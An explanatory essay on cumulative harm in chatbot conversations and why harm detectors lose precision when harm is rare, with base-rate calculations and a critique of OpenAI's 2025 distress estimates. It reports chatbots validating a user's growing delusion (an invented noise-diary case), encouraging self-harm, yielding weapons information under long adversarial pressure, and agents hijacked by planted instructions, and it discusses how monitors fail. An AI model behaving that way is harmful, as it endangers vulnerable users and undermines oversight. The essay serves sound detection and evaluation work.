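# How common cumulative harm is in real chatbot conversations, and what that does to the precision of harm detectors

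## Cumulative harm, prevalence and the errors a detector makes

Cumulative harm from a chatbot develops over a long conversation, or several, and can't be seen in any single message. For example, a false belief may grow stronger each time the chatbot goes along with it, a lonely person may come to depend on the chatbot and give up friendships, or suicidal thinking may turn into a plan over several weeks. Concern has grown as people have begun using general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in their private lives. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK in which 33% reported using AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. Companies and researchers look for cumulative harm with detectors, programs that read conversations and flag the ones that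 seem harmful. How likely a flagged conversation is to be harmful depends heavily on how common the harm is.

In an invented case, a woman who sleeps badly asks a chatbot to help her write a polite note to her upstairs neighbour about noise at night, and it does. Two days later she mentions that the noise starts whenever she goes to bed. The chatbot answers that this must be exhausting and suggests keeping a diary. She returns with the diary, says she now hears the noise in the kitchen too, and asks the chatbot to put the entries in a table. It does, and adds that the pattern looks consistent. She then writes that her brother doubts anyone is making the noise on purpose, and the chatbot replies that she knows her own home best. Finally she asks how to sleep safely in a car, and the chatbot gives sensible advice about ventilation and where to park.

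A reviewer who saw any one of these exchanges alone would let it pass, since keeping a noise diary and parking somewhere well lit are both ordinary advice. Read in order, the exchanges show a person moving from an annoyance to what may be a belief that someone is persecuting her. The chatbot made each step a little easier by tabulating the evidence, siding with her against the one person who doubted it, and helping her leave her flat.

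Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use a similar term, "accumulative AI risk", for risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of exchanges between a user and an AI system. They add that length is not a problem in itself, since repetition also teaches and supports people. The risk can also build up across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look benign until someone connects them with signs of distress from an earlier conversation.

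Peart and her co-authors tested how much it matters whether signs of distress appear together or are spread across a conversation. They worked with three community mental health support workers to write five cues, such as poor sleep, poor appetite and withdrawal from others. They put these into a scripted everyday conversation of 21 turns, either all in the last message or one at a time along the way. The support workers wanted almost the same response in both cases, but the chatbots did worse when the cues were spread out. GPT-5.5 met the workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the cues came together and in 3% when they were spread out, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 97% to 87%. The scoring covered only the reply at turn 21, so a chatbot that had already pointed the user towards help at turn 16 got no credit for it. This probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, though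 it is still large.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression or mania. Scores for concerning chatbot behaviour rose with the number of turns, most steeply for mania and psychosis. However, the simulated users were trying to provoke a failure, and each conversation stopped once one had occurred, so the design itself would make many conversations end on their worst reply. In some conversations, risk rose and then fell.

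Some failures late in a long chat are not cumulative harm in the sense used here. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a simulated user press three models for dangerous medical or weapons information. Under this pressure, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 15–44% at turn 101 (counting both sides' turns). But a reviewer can recognise weapons instructions from the reply that contains them, and an ordinary message-by-message filter has a fair chance of catching that reply. The conversation about the noise contains no single message that such a filter could catch.

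### Signal, reply, accumulation, outcome

Headlines about chatbot harm tend to merge four things. A distress signal is something in a user's messages that suggests psychosis, mania, suicidal planning or unhealthy attachment. A poor reply is a chatbot message with a fault in it. Accumulation is the build-up over the conversation. The outcome is what happens in the user's life, such as a lost job, a hospital admission, a death or nothing much.

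A person can arrive with suicidal thoughts that have nothing to do with the chatbot, and the chatbot can respond well. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, and labelled the users' and chatbots' messages separately. They confirmed 69 messages in which users voiced thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. Counting all 69 as harm done by a chatbot would greatly overcount such harm, even in this group, which was selected because its members reported harm.

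A transcript contains the chatbot's replies in full. This is one reason the detectors that Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built at Microsoft, described in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, read only the chatbot's side of the conversation. They look for eight defined behaviours, including claiming emotions and promising unconditional agreement. A transcript contains a distress signal only if the person typed it, and a reader still has to tell sincere remarks from role-play and recognise euphemisms.

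Accumulation is harder to count, because someone has to read the whole history, including other conversations, and then judge where the exchange was heading. Part of the pattern can be counted, though. In a set of delusion-related chats, Akpinar and colleagues found that when one chatbot reply played on the user's attachment to the chatbot, the next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do so too. They treat this as structure in the chatbot's behaviour and do not call it harm, which seems right.

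A transcript usually doesn't show whether a conversation led to harm. Sometimes a user comes back to say "I should have listened to my own intuition", one of the phrases in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). But they warn that the absence of such messages doesn't show that there was no harm, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. They therefore separate a conversation's *potential* to distort someone's beliefs or actions from distortion that visibly occurred. Moore's group knew that harm had occurred in the cases whose logs they studied because they had accounts from the participants and their families, and in some cases from journalists who had checked the events. Even when the outcome is known, the cause remains uncertain. Li and colleagues point out that if someone grows more isolated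 while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to the assistant because of the isolation, or both.

### What a rate is a share of

A rate can be a share of messages, conversations, or users active in a week. The same traffic gives a different rate for each of these units of count.

Suppose 1,000 people each hold five conversations with a chatbot in a week, and each conversation contains ten messages from the user. Two of these people write about suicide, one in three messages spread over two conversations and the other in two messages of a single conversation. That makes 5 messages out of 50,000 (0.01%), 3 conversations out of 5,000 (0.06%) and 2 people out of 1,000 (0.2%). A conversation counts if any message in it does, and a person counts if any of their conversations does, so the rate rises from messages to conversations to people.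 Counting over a month instead of a week would usually raise the share of users further. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows the same pattern, with possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of a week's active users but in 0.01% of messages.

The rate usually climbs in this way, but it doesn't have to. If those two people had written 1,000 such messages between them, the message rate would have been about 2%, ten times the rate per user. Real logs can be uneven enough for this to matter. The 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues produced 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The mean conversation had 82 messages and the median had 14, so a minority of very long conversations holds most of the text. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion apps, found the same pattern in Replika, where transcripts average 564 turns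 and a few very long ones dominate the total.

Cumulative harm has to be measured over at least a whole conversation, because by definition no single message shows it. If the harm built up over several conversations, it can only be measured properly by counting the people affected. A company that reports a share of messages can only be measuring distress signals or poor replies.

Prevalence is the true share of users, conversations or messages in real traffic that have a given property. Nobody reads all the traffic, so companies and researchers estimate prevalence with detectors, which make mistakes.

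### Score, threshold, flag

A typical detector gives each piece of text a score. Its operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it (or, in some systems, at or above it). Moore and colleagues had a language model rate each message from 0 to 10 for how well it matched a description such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts". They set the threshold at seven for most descriptions, and at nine for those about self-harm and violence, to keep false flags to a minimum. The model saw each message together with the three before it. Four messages are usually enough to recognise a suicidal remark, but far too few to recognise cumulative harm in a case like that of the woman with the noise diary.

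Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but makes it miss more harmful cases. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. Using two detectors in sequence can ease this tradeoff. Akpinar's group first ran a faster classifier, with its threshold set as high as possible while still catching at least 90% of the true cases in their development data. A slower language model then checked the cases it flagged.

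A detector's builders test it on conversations that people have already labelled. The invented counts below are for a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

*Recall* is the share of truly harmful cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 5 out of 100, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. The detector raised 95 flags and 90 of them were right, which gives about 95%. (The *flag rate*, the share of all cases that it flags, rightly or wrongly, is 95 out of 200, or 47.5%.)

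People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are false, and the two happen to be nearly equal in this table. The false-positive rate is a fraction of all harmless conversations, while the share of false flags is a fraction of all flagged conversations. Recall and the false-positive rate each use only one row of the table. Precision uses the first column, which includes both rows, so it depends on how many harmful and how many harmless conversations were in the test.

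Precision is also the easiest of the three to check once a detector is running, because someone only has to read the flagged messages. Two members of Moore's team read every message that their model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85% precision) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). Measuring recall also requires reading messages the detector did not flag, and when harm is rare, someone has to read a great many of them to find a few harmful ones.

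### Where the test conversations come from

The effort of finding harmful conversations also shapes the labelled datasets people use to build and test detectors. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a builder would have to read about 100,000 random conversations to find 100 harmful ones. Hardly anyone does this. Builders instead collect conversations from sources where harm is more common, or create harmful examples themselves.

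Moore's group went to people who had reported harm, many of them through a support group. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) starts from 18 documented real cases and expands them into 2,160 scenarios by varying age, gender and social position, with five versions of each combination. Each scenario keeps the core pattern of its original case, so a detector that does well on all 2,160 has been tested on closer to 18 kinds of harm than 2,160. Akpinar's group wrote prompts to provoke the behaviours they were studying, but only 2.7% of their 373,873 labels were positive. They chose a balanced sample of labels to check by hand rather than a random one, because true cases are rare and full labelling is expensive. They also state that the collection is not meant to estimate how common the behaviours are in natural conversation.

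So the builder of a dataset determines its *dataset harm rate*, the share of examples labelled harmful, either on purpose or through how the cases were collected. In the table it was 50%. This is a legitimate choice, because if a test set had only two or three harmful conversations, recall would change greatly depending on whether the detector happened to flag one of them.

The harmless conversations need as much thought as the harmful ones. If all the harmful conversations are long and emotional and all the harmless ones are short requests for recipes, a detector can score well by measuring length or checking for the word "lonely". To block such shortcuts, builders add *matched benign controls*, which are long, harmless conversations that resemble the harmful ones in length, topic or tone. *SafeDream* (2026), a study of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), pairs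 each attack with a generated harmless conversation on the same topic and with about the same number of turns, so that only the course of the conversation differs. Peart and colleagues use the same script with the five cues removed as their control. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated a psychologically healthy adult who wanted the same kinds of things from the chatbot as the vulnerable users did, and the chatbots scored lower for concerning behaviour with this adult than with the vulnerable users.

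Matched controls make a test harder and better at showing whether a detector responds to the harm itself or only to its context, but they do not make the test set representative of ordinary use. *Random benign traffic*, meaning harmless conversations sampled at random from real use, mostly concerns everyday and technical matters. Akpinar's cheap classifier flagged 37.8% of chatbot replies in chats from the population that Moore's group had studied, and 3.2% in a random sample of English conversations from WildChat, a large public collection. Neither figure is a prevalence, because nobody had labelled either set for the eight behaviours.

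The detector in the table was tested on a set in which half the conversations were harmful, and 95% of its flags were correct. In a real service, most conversations are about things like spreadsheets, homework and dinner, and few are harmful. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, a smaller share of its flags would be correct there.

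## How precision falls when harm is rarer than in the test set

The detector in the 200-conversation test had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose both rates stay the same in real traffic, where 1% of conversations are harmful. Out of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 are harmful, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of its 5,850 flags are right, so its precision is 15%, down from 95% in the test.

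The general formula follows the same steps. The share of all cases that are harmful and flagged is the prevalence times the recall. The share that are harmless and flagged is one minus the prevalence, times the false-positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The table keeps recall at 90% and the false-positive rate at 5%, and changes only the prevalence.

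| Prevalence | True flags per 100,000 cases | False flags per 100,000 cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.15% | 135 | 4,993 | 2.6% |
| 0.07% | 63 | 4,997 | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The 0.15% and 0.07% rows use OpenAI's 2025 estimates of the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning and of psychosis or mania, respectively. These are rates of distress signals, used here as stand-ins because nobody knows the prevalence of cumulative harm. As prevalence falls below 1%, the number of false flags hardly changes, because almost every case is already harmless, while the number of true flags falls in proportion to prevalence.

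If 0.15% of a service's 800 million weekly users are true cases, that is 1.2 million people. The detector flags 1.08 million of them and misses 120,000. It also wrongly flags about 39.9 million of the other 798.8 million users, or about 37 for every true case it flags. At five minutes per flag, reviewing one week's flags would take about 85,000 people working full time.

Such a detector still has some use, because true cases are about 17 times as common among the people it flags (2.6%) as among all users (0.15%). It may be good enough for a first pass before a more careful check, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for calling someone's family or the police.

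If the detector caught every true case, its precision at 0.15% prevalence would rise only from 2.6% to 2.9%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 5.1%. For half of all flags to be right, the false-positive rate has to equal prevalence × recall / (1 − prevalence). With recall at 90%, that is about 0.135% when the prevalence is 0.15%, and 0.063% when it is 0.07%. The detector's actual rate of 5% is 37 times the first figure and 79 times the second.

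### An old argument

Psychologists worked this out in the 1950s, and suicide was one of their first examples. Rosen (1954) used it in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955) turned it into a general standard for psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone (base rate is an older term for prevalence). They also complained that publications on tests "virtually never reported" base rates, so readers could seldom tell whether a test met the standard.

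At a prevalence of 0.15%, the detector in the table is right 95.0% of the time, less often than a program that never flags anything, which is right 99.85% of the time. But this comparison gives a missed suicide plan the same weight as a mistaken flag, and few people would consider them equally bad.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the argument to computer security. Its example is a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 is suspicious. If a detector caught every suspicious record and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would only reduce that share to 58%. With full recall but a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the share would be about 2%. Axelsson concluded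 that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system.

He also asked how many false alarms people would tolerate. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships led him to think that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. If he is right, a system whose flags people have to read would need more than the 50% precision worked out above to keep most readers' trust.

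Test results still tend not to show this drop in precision. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors for hijacked AI agents. These agents are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can take them over by planting instructions in what they read. The researchers audited eleven evaluations, in which attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and found that none varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had an 87.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, because it compares one attack with one harmless session. At the threshold they used, the detector caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions. At those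 rates, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks, and only 0.4% would be if 0.1% were.

### What a score of 0.90 means

Many detectors give a score that is meant as a probability. If a detector was trained on a dataset that is half harmful, a score of 0.90 means that about 90% of similar conversations in that dataset are harmful. In real traffic, where harm is rarer, the share is far lower.

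The correction is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' theorem splits the odds that a given conversation is harmful into two factors:

odds of harm for this conversation = likelihood ratio × overall odds of harm

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a conversation like the one being scored appears among harmful conversations than among harmless ones. It depends on what the two kinds of conversation look like, not on how many there are of each. In a balanced dataset the overall odds of harm are 1, so a score of 0.90 implies a likelihood ratio of 9. In traffic with a prevalence of 0.15%, the overall odds are 0.0015 / 0.9985, or about 0.0015. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 0.0135, or a probability of about 1.3%.

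For any dataset, the correction is:

real odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in traffic / odds of harm in the dataset)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula for two classes, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives it for any number of classes. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a score of 0.99 on balanced data becomes a 13% probability of harm, and a score of 0.999 becomes 60%. The score must be above 0.9985 for a conversation to be more likely harmful than harmless.

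Saerens and his co-authors tried the correction on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each of two classes, then tested it on sets in which 10% of cases belonged to the first class. The network classified 90.1% of cases correctly with its raw scores. Correcting the scores with the true rate raised this to 94.0% without retraining the network.

However, the correction doesn't make a detector better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. It lowers every score but keeps their order, so for a detector that only decides whether to flag, it has the same effect as raising the threshold. It also needs scores that match the true probabilities in the dataset. The 0-to-10 ratings that Moore and colleagues got from a language model are not probabilities, so someone would first have to measure how often a message rated 8, for example, is a true case.

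These calculations, and the ones below, also assume that harmful conversations look the same in the dataset as in real traffic, that harmless ones do too, and that only the proportions differ. Elkan states this assumption, as do Saerens and colleagues, who explain that it holds when the builder of a dataset picks examples only by their label. Here that would mean one random draw from all harmful conversations and another from all harmless ones, which builders of chatbot-harm datasets rarely come close to. The precision formula is still correct, but the 5% used in it may be wrong for real traffic. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, one detector's precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the mix of harmless sessions changed.

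### Why a threshold chosen on balanced data is too low

Standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly. Elkan notes that with two classes, this means flagging every case that scores above 0.5. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, writes accuracy as prevalence × recall plus (1 − prevalence) × the share of harmless cases left unflagged. On balanced data, raising recall by one percentage point therefore improves accuracy as much as lowering the false-positive rate by one point. At a prevalence of 0.15%, there are about 666 harmless cases for every harmful one, so one point of false-positive rate affects about 666 times as many people as one point of recall.

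F1, another common measure, has the same weakness on balanced data. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and on a balanced set the precision is far too high. The next table compares two thresholds for one invented detector.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 92.5% | 80.0% |
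| F1, balanced data | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Precision at 0.15% prevalence | 2.6% | 47% |
| F1 at 0.15% prevalence | 0.05 | 0.53 |

A builder who chooses a threshold by its accuracy or F1 on balanced data will pick the lower one. In real traffic, the lower threshold produces 37 false flags for every true flag, while the higher threshold produces about one per true flag.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows a similar effect. It tests whether language models can tell from the early, innocent-looking steps of an AI agent's plan that the plan will end in an unethical act. Half of its 1,000 plans do. A program that flagged every plan would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.667, and two small models scored exactly that on average. Gemma3-27B scored 0.839 and gpt-oss-120B scored 0.455. *PreAct-Bench* also recalculates precision for a rate of 8%, roughly the share of real user requests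 that are malicious, which it uses as the closest proxy for how often models misbehave. At that rate, 35% of Gemma's flags would be right, compared with 90% of gpt-oss's. But gpt-oss missed 62% of the unethical plans and Gemma missed 14%, so neither would be good enough as a monitor. F1 on balanced data doesn't show that most of Gemma's flags would be false alarms at the lower rate.

The higher threshold in the table misses 40% of true cases, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. If correct decisions have no downside, Elkan's rule is to flag a case when its real probability of harm exceeds F/(F + M), where F is how bad a false flag is and M is how bad a miss is. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false flag. The operator should then flag any case whose real probability is above 1/21, or 4.8%, which at a prevalence of 0.15% means a balanced-data score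 above 0.97. A score threshold of 0.5 would be right only if a miss were 666 times as bad as a false flag.

A ratio of 666 might be defensible for some uses. If a flag only makes the chatbot show a helpline number, a false flag briefly irritates a user, while a missed suicide plan could lead to a death. The same ratio is much harder to defend if a flag leads to a stranger reading someone's private messages. So an operator who responds to flags in several ways probably needs several thresholds.

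Retraining the detector on data with a realistic share of harm may not work better than moving its threshold. Elkan found that changing the balance of a training set has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He recommends training on the data as they are and then calculating the right decision from the probabilities. He was writing long before detectors were built on language models, and his finding may not hold for them, but moving a threshold is easy enough to try first.

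### Checking every message

An operator who wants to step in before a long conversation goes badly wrong has to check it repeatedly, perhaps after every message, and each check is another chance for a false flag. Medical screening mostly avoids this additional problem because a patient takes a test once.

If the chance of a false flag on any one harmless message is *f*, and errors on different messages are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A detector that wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages would therefore wrongly flag about 1% of harmless 100-message conversations (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). If 0.15% of conversations are harmful and the detector catches 90% of them, its precision would be 93% with a false-positive rate of 0.01% per conversation, but only 12% with a rate of 1%. To reach 50% precision on 100-message conversations, the detector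 could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 74,000.

False flags are also concentrated in the longest conversations, so heavy users will be flagged more often simply because they write a lot. With a false-flag rate of 0.01% per message, a harmless conversation of 14 messages has a 0.14% chance of being flagged, and one of 1,000 messages has a 9.5% chance. The median conversation in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected had 14 messages.

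False flags in a conversation are rarely independent, because whatever caused one tends to come up again. Someone writing a crime novel with a chatbot's help, for example, may set off a suicide detector in chapter after chapter. With 100 messages per conversation and a false-flag rate of 0.01% per message, there is on average one false flag per 100 harmless conversations, however the flags cluster. Dividing that average by the average number of false flags per affected conversation gives the share of harmless conversations affected. If affected conversations get five false flags each, the share is 0.2%, compared with about 1% if errors were independent. If the detector wrongly flags either every message in a conversation or none, the share falls to 0.01%, the per-message rate. The true figure therefore lies between 0.01% and about 1%.

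Correlation between checks helps precision, but it also means that the detector wrongly flags the same people repeatedly, so checking them again won't clear them. It also limits how much repeated checks improve recall. A detector with a 30% chance of catching a harmful conversation at each check would catch 97% of them in ten independent checks. But if it misses a conversation because the user writes in euphemisms, it will probably miss it all ten times.

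A cumulative-harm detector's errors should be strongly correlated from one check to the next. It has to read the conversation so far at each check, so at message 60 it is judging almost the same text as at message 59. A detector that judges each message or step separately, and flags the whole conversation or session if any one looks bad, has less protection against false alarms adding up. For example, the released monitor AlignmentCheck, which Abbasi and colleagues tested, uses a language model to judge each step an agent takes and flags the session if any step is flagged. Running on an openly available model, it caught 90% of hijacked sessions on one benchmark but also flagged 17% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be right.

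An operator can learn how much correlation matters for a given detector only by measuring the false-positive rate on whole conversations, or on users over a week if the operator acts on users. Multiplying the per-message rate by the number of messages gives only an upper bound on that rate.

### How many harmless conversations a test needs

If a detector needs a false-positive rate near 0.1%, testing it on 100 harmless conversations can't show that it meets that target. In the invented test, the detector wrongly flagged 5 of 100. The 95% confidence interval for that 5% rate, calculated by the standard exact method, runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so precision at a prevalence of 0.15% could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.6%.

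*The First Positive* (2022) describes a family's experience of the same difficulty. One of its authors had a baby, Casey, who tested positive for a condition, and he wanted to know how likely it was that Casey really had it. The answer ranged from 1.7% to 100%, depending on which reasonable false-positive rate he and his co-authors assumed.

A detector that raises no false flags in a test can still have low precision where harm is rare. If its true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false flags in *n* harmless conversations is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *f* is about 3. A rate higher than 3/*n* would produce at least one false flag more than 95% of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the rate. If there are no false flags in 100 harmless conversations, the bound is 3%. A detector with that rate and 90% recall would have a precision of about 4% if 0.15%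 of conversations were harmful.

The bound also determines how many harmless conversations a test needs to support a given claim about the false-positive rate. A detector must process about 2,200 without a false flag to show that its rate is below 0.135%, which is low enough for 50% precision at a prevalence of 0.15%. It needs about 6,000 to show a rate below 0.05%, and about 30,000 to show one below 0.01%. These are minimums, because a single false flag among the 6,000 would raise the bound from 0.05% to about 0.08%.

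One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. They calculate that its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, which would lower its precision to 77% if 2% of sessions were attacks. If only 0.15% were attacks, the same false-positive rate would lower its precision to about 22%.

The conversations also have to be a random sample of the traffic and independent of one another. Six thousand conversations from 60 users, or 6,000 variations on a few scripts, hold much less information than 6,000 independent ones. Testers don't have to read the whole sample, though. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a random sample of 6,000 contains about nine true cases, so nearly all the conversations the detector doesn't flag are harmless. Testers need only read the flagged ones and set aside the true cases.

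### Working back from flags to prevalence

The same arithmetic can be run backwards to estimate prevalence from a detector's flags. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the flag rate itself is a bad estimate. With 90% recall, a 5% false-positive rate and a prevalence of 0.15%, the detector flags 5.13% of cases, 34 times the true prevalence.

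Their correction starts from the two sources of flags:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In this example, the estimate is (5.1275% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 0.15%, which matches the true rate. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight error in either can exceed the difference itself. Suppose the analyst assumes a false-positive rate of 5%. If the real rate is 5.1%, the estimate is 0.27%, nearly double the truth. If the real rate is 4.9%, the estimate is 0.03%, and if it is 4.8%, the estimate is below zero.

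According to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a result below zero means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. The correction also needs exact values for both error rates, which are very hard to obtain, according to the documentation of a software package from the Bristol Vaccine Centre.

To estimate a prevalence of 0.15% to within 0.05 percentage points, an analyst using this detector would need to measure its false-positive rate on about a million harmless conversations. With the stricter threshold from the earlier table (60% recall, 0.1% false positives), about 43,000 would be enough.

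The method can be inaccurate even under favorable conditions. In the artificial-data experiment by Saerens and colleagues, a general version of this correction estimated a true rate of 10% as 18.1% on average. Much of the overestimate probably arose because they measured the error rates on the training data, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes. Their own method, which repeatedly re-estimates the rate from the corrected scores, gave 14.7%. Errors of about five or eight percentage points would make either method useless for a harm that affects one person in 700 (about 0.14%).

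Reading a sample of the flags works much better, and it takes a thousand readings instead of a million. Prevalence also equals flag rate × precision / recall, and reviewers can measure precision directly. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen flags from this detector and confirm 26, the estimated prevalence is 5.13% × 2.6% / 90%, or about 0.15%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.10% to 0.22%. The estimate still depends on the reviewers' judgement and on the recall, which they can't learn from flagged conversations. If the detector catches 45% of true cases instead of 90%, the true prevalence is twice the estimate.

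## OpenAI's 2025 estimates of psychosis, suicidal planning and emotional reliance

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users, including the 0.15% and 0.07% used above, come from a post OpenAI published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI estimated the share of weekly users and the share of messages showing each of three kinds of distress signal, and called the estimates an initial analysis.

| Signal | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
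|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Because the broader definition includes the narrower one, at least 0.15% of users must have met it, and the share could have been several times that.

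The three groups can also overlap, since one person can show signs of both suicidal planning and emotional reliance in the same week. The share of users in at least one group is 0.37%, the sum of the three rates, if nobody belongs to more than one. It is 0.15% if the groups overlap as much as possible.

Rounding matters for the smallest number. A published 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range.

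The 0.07% refers to emergencies related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI's definitions also cover milder signs, such as an isolated delusion, but it published no separate rate for them. If a detector had flagged the woman with the noise diary at all, she would probably have fallen into that milder group for most of her story.

### How OpenAI made the estimates

OpenAI starts with detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the properties of sensitive conversations and desirable replies. The guide for emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside experts review the definitions. An automated system then flags conversations, and OpenAI estimates from real traffic how common each signal is.

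More than 170 clinicians contributed. OpenAI lists their tasks as writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating those replies for safety and giving general advice. It doesn't list reading a sample of flagged users' messages to check whether the flags were right. Some may have done so, but as described, their work supports the definitions and the judgements of ChatGPT's replies much more than it supports the six numbers in the table.

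The post doesn't give the detector's recall, false-positive rate or threshold. It also has no error bars, sample size or breakdown by country or language, and it doesn't specify which week the user figures describe or whether "messages" includes the chatbot's own. Most importantly, readers can't tell whether 0.07% is the share of users the detector flagged or an estimate that OpenAI corrected for the detector's mistakes.

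OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a companion document published the same day. A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. The addendum reports scores for ChatGPT's replies on sets of difficult test conversations. It doesn't report how common such conversations are, and it fills none of the gaps described above.

The sample size is probably the least important piece of missing information. If OpenAI had checked 100,000 randomly chosen users and found 70 with signs of psychosis or mania, the 95% confidence interval from sampling error alone would be about 0.055% to 0.088%. With a million users and 700 cases, it would narrow to about 0.065% to 0.075%. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of weekly users, so it could easily draw a sample that large. The detector's errors don't shrink as the sample grows, and they could be much larger than the sampling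 error.

OpenAI partly acknowledges this, warning that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers significantly, and that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change.

### The one-in-10,000 disease

In a footnote to the post, OpenAI compares its tradeoff between precision and recall to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

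OpenAI reports signs of psychosis or mania in one in 10,000 messages, the same rate as the disease in the example. Among a million people, 100 have the disease. A test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people finds 99 of the sick and flags 9,999 of the healthy, or 101 false alarms for each real case detected. If the test is right 99.9% of the time for both groups, there are still ten false alarms for each real case detected. It must be right 99.99% of the time before false alarms are as few as real cases detected.

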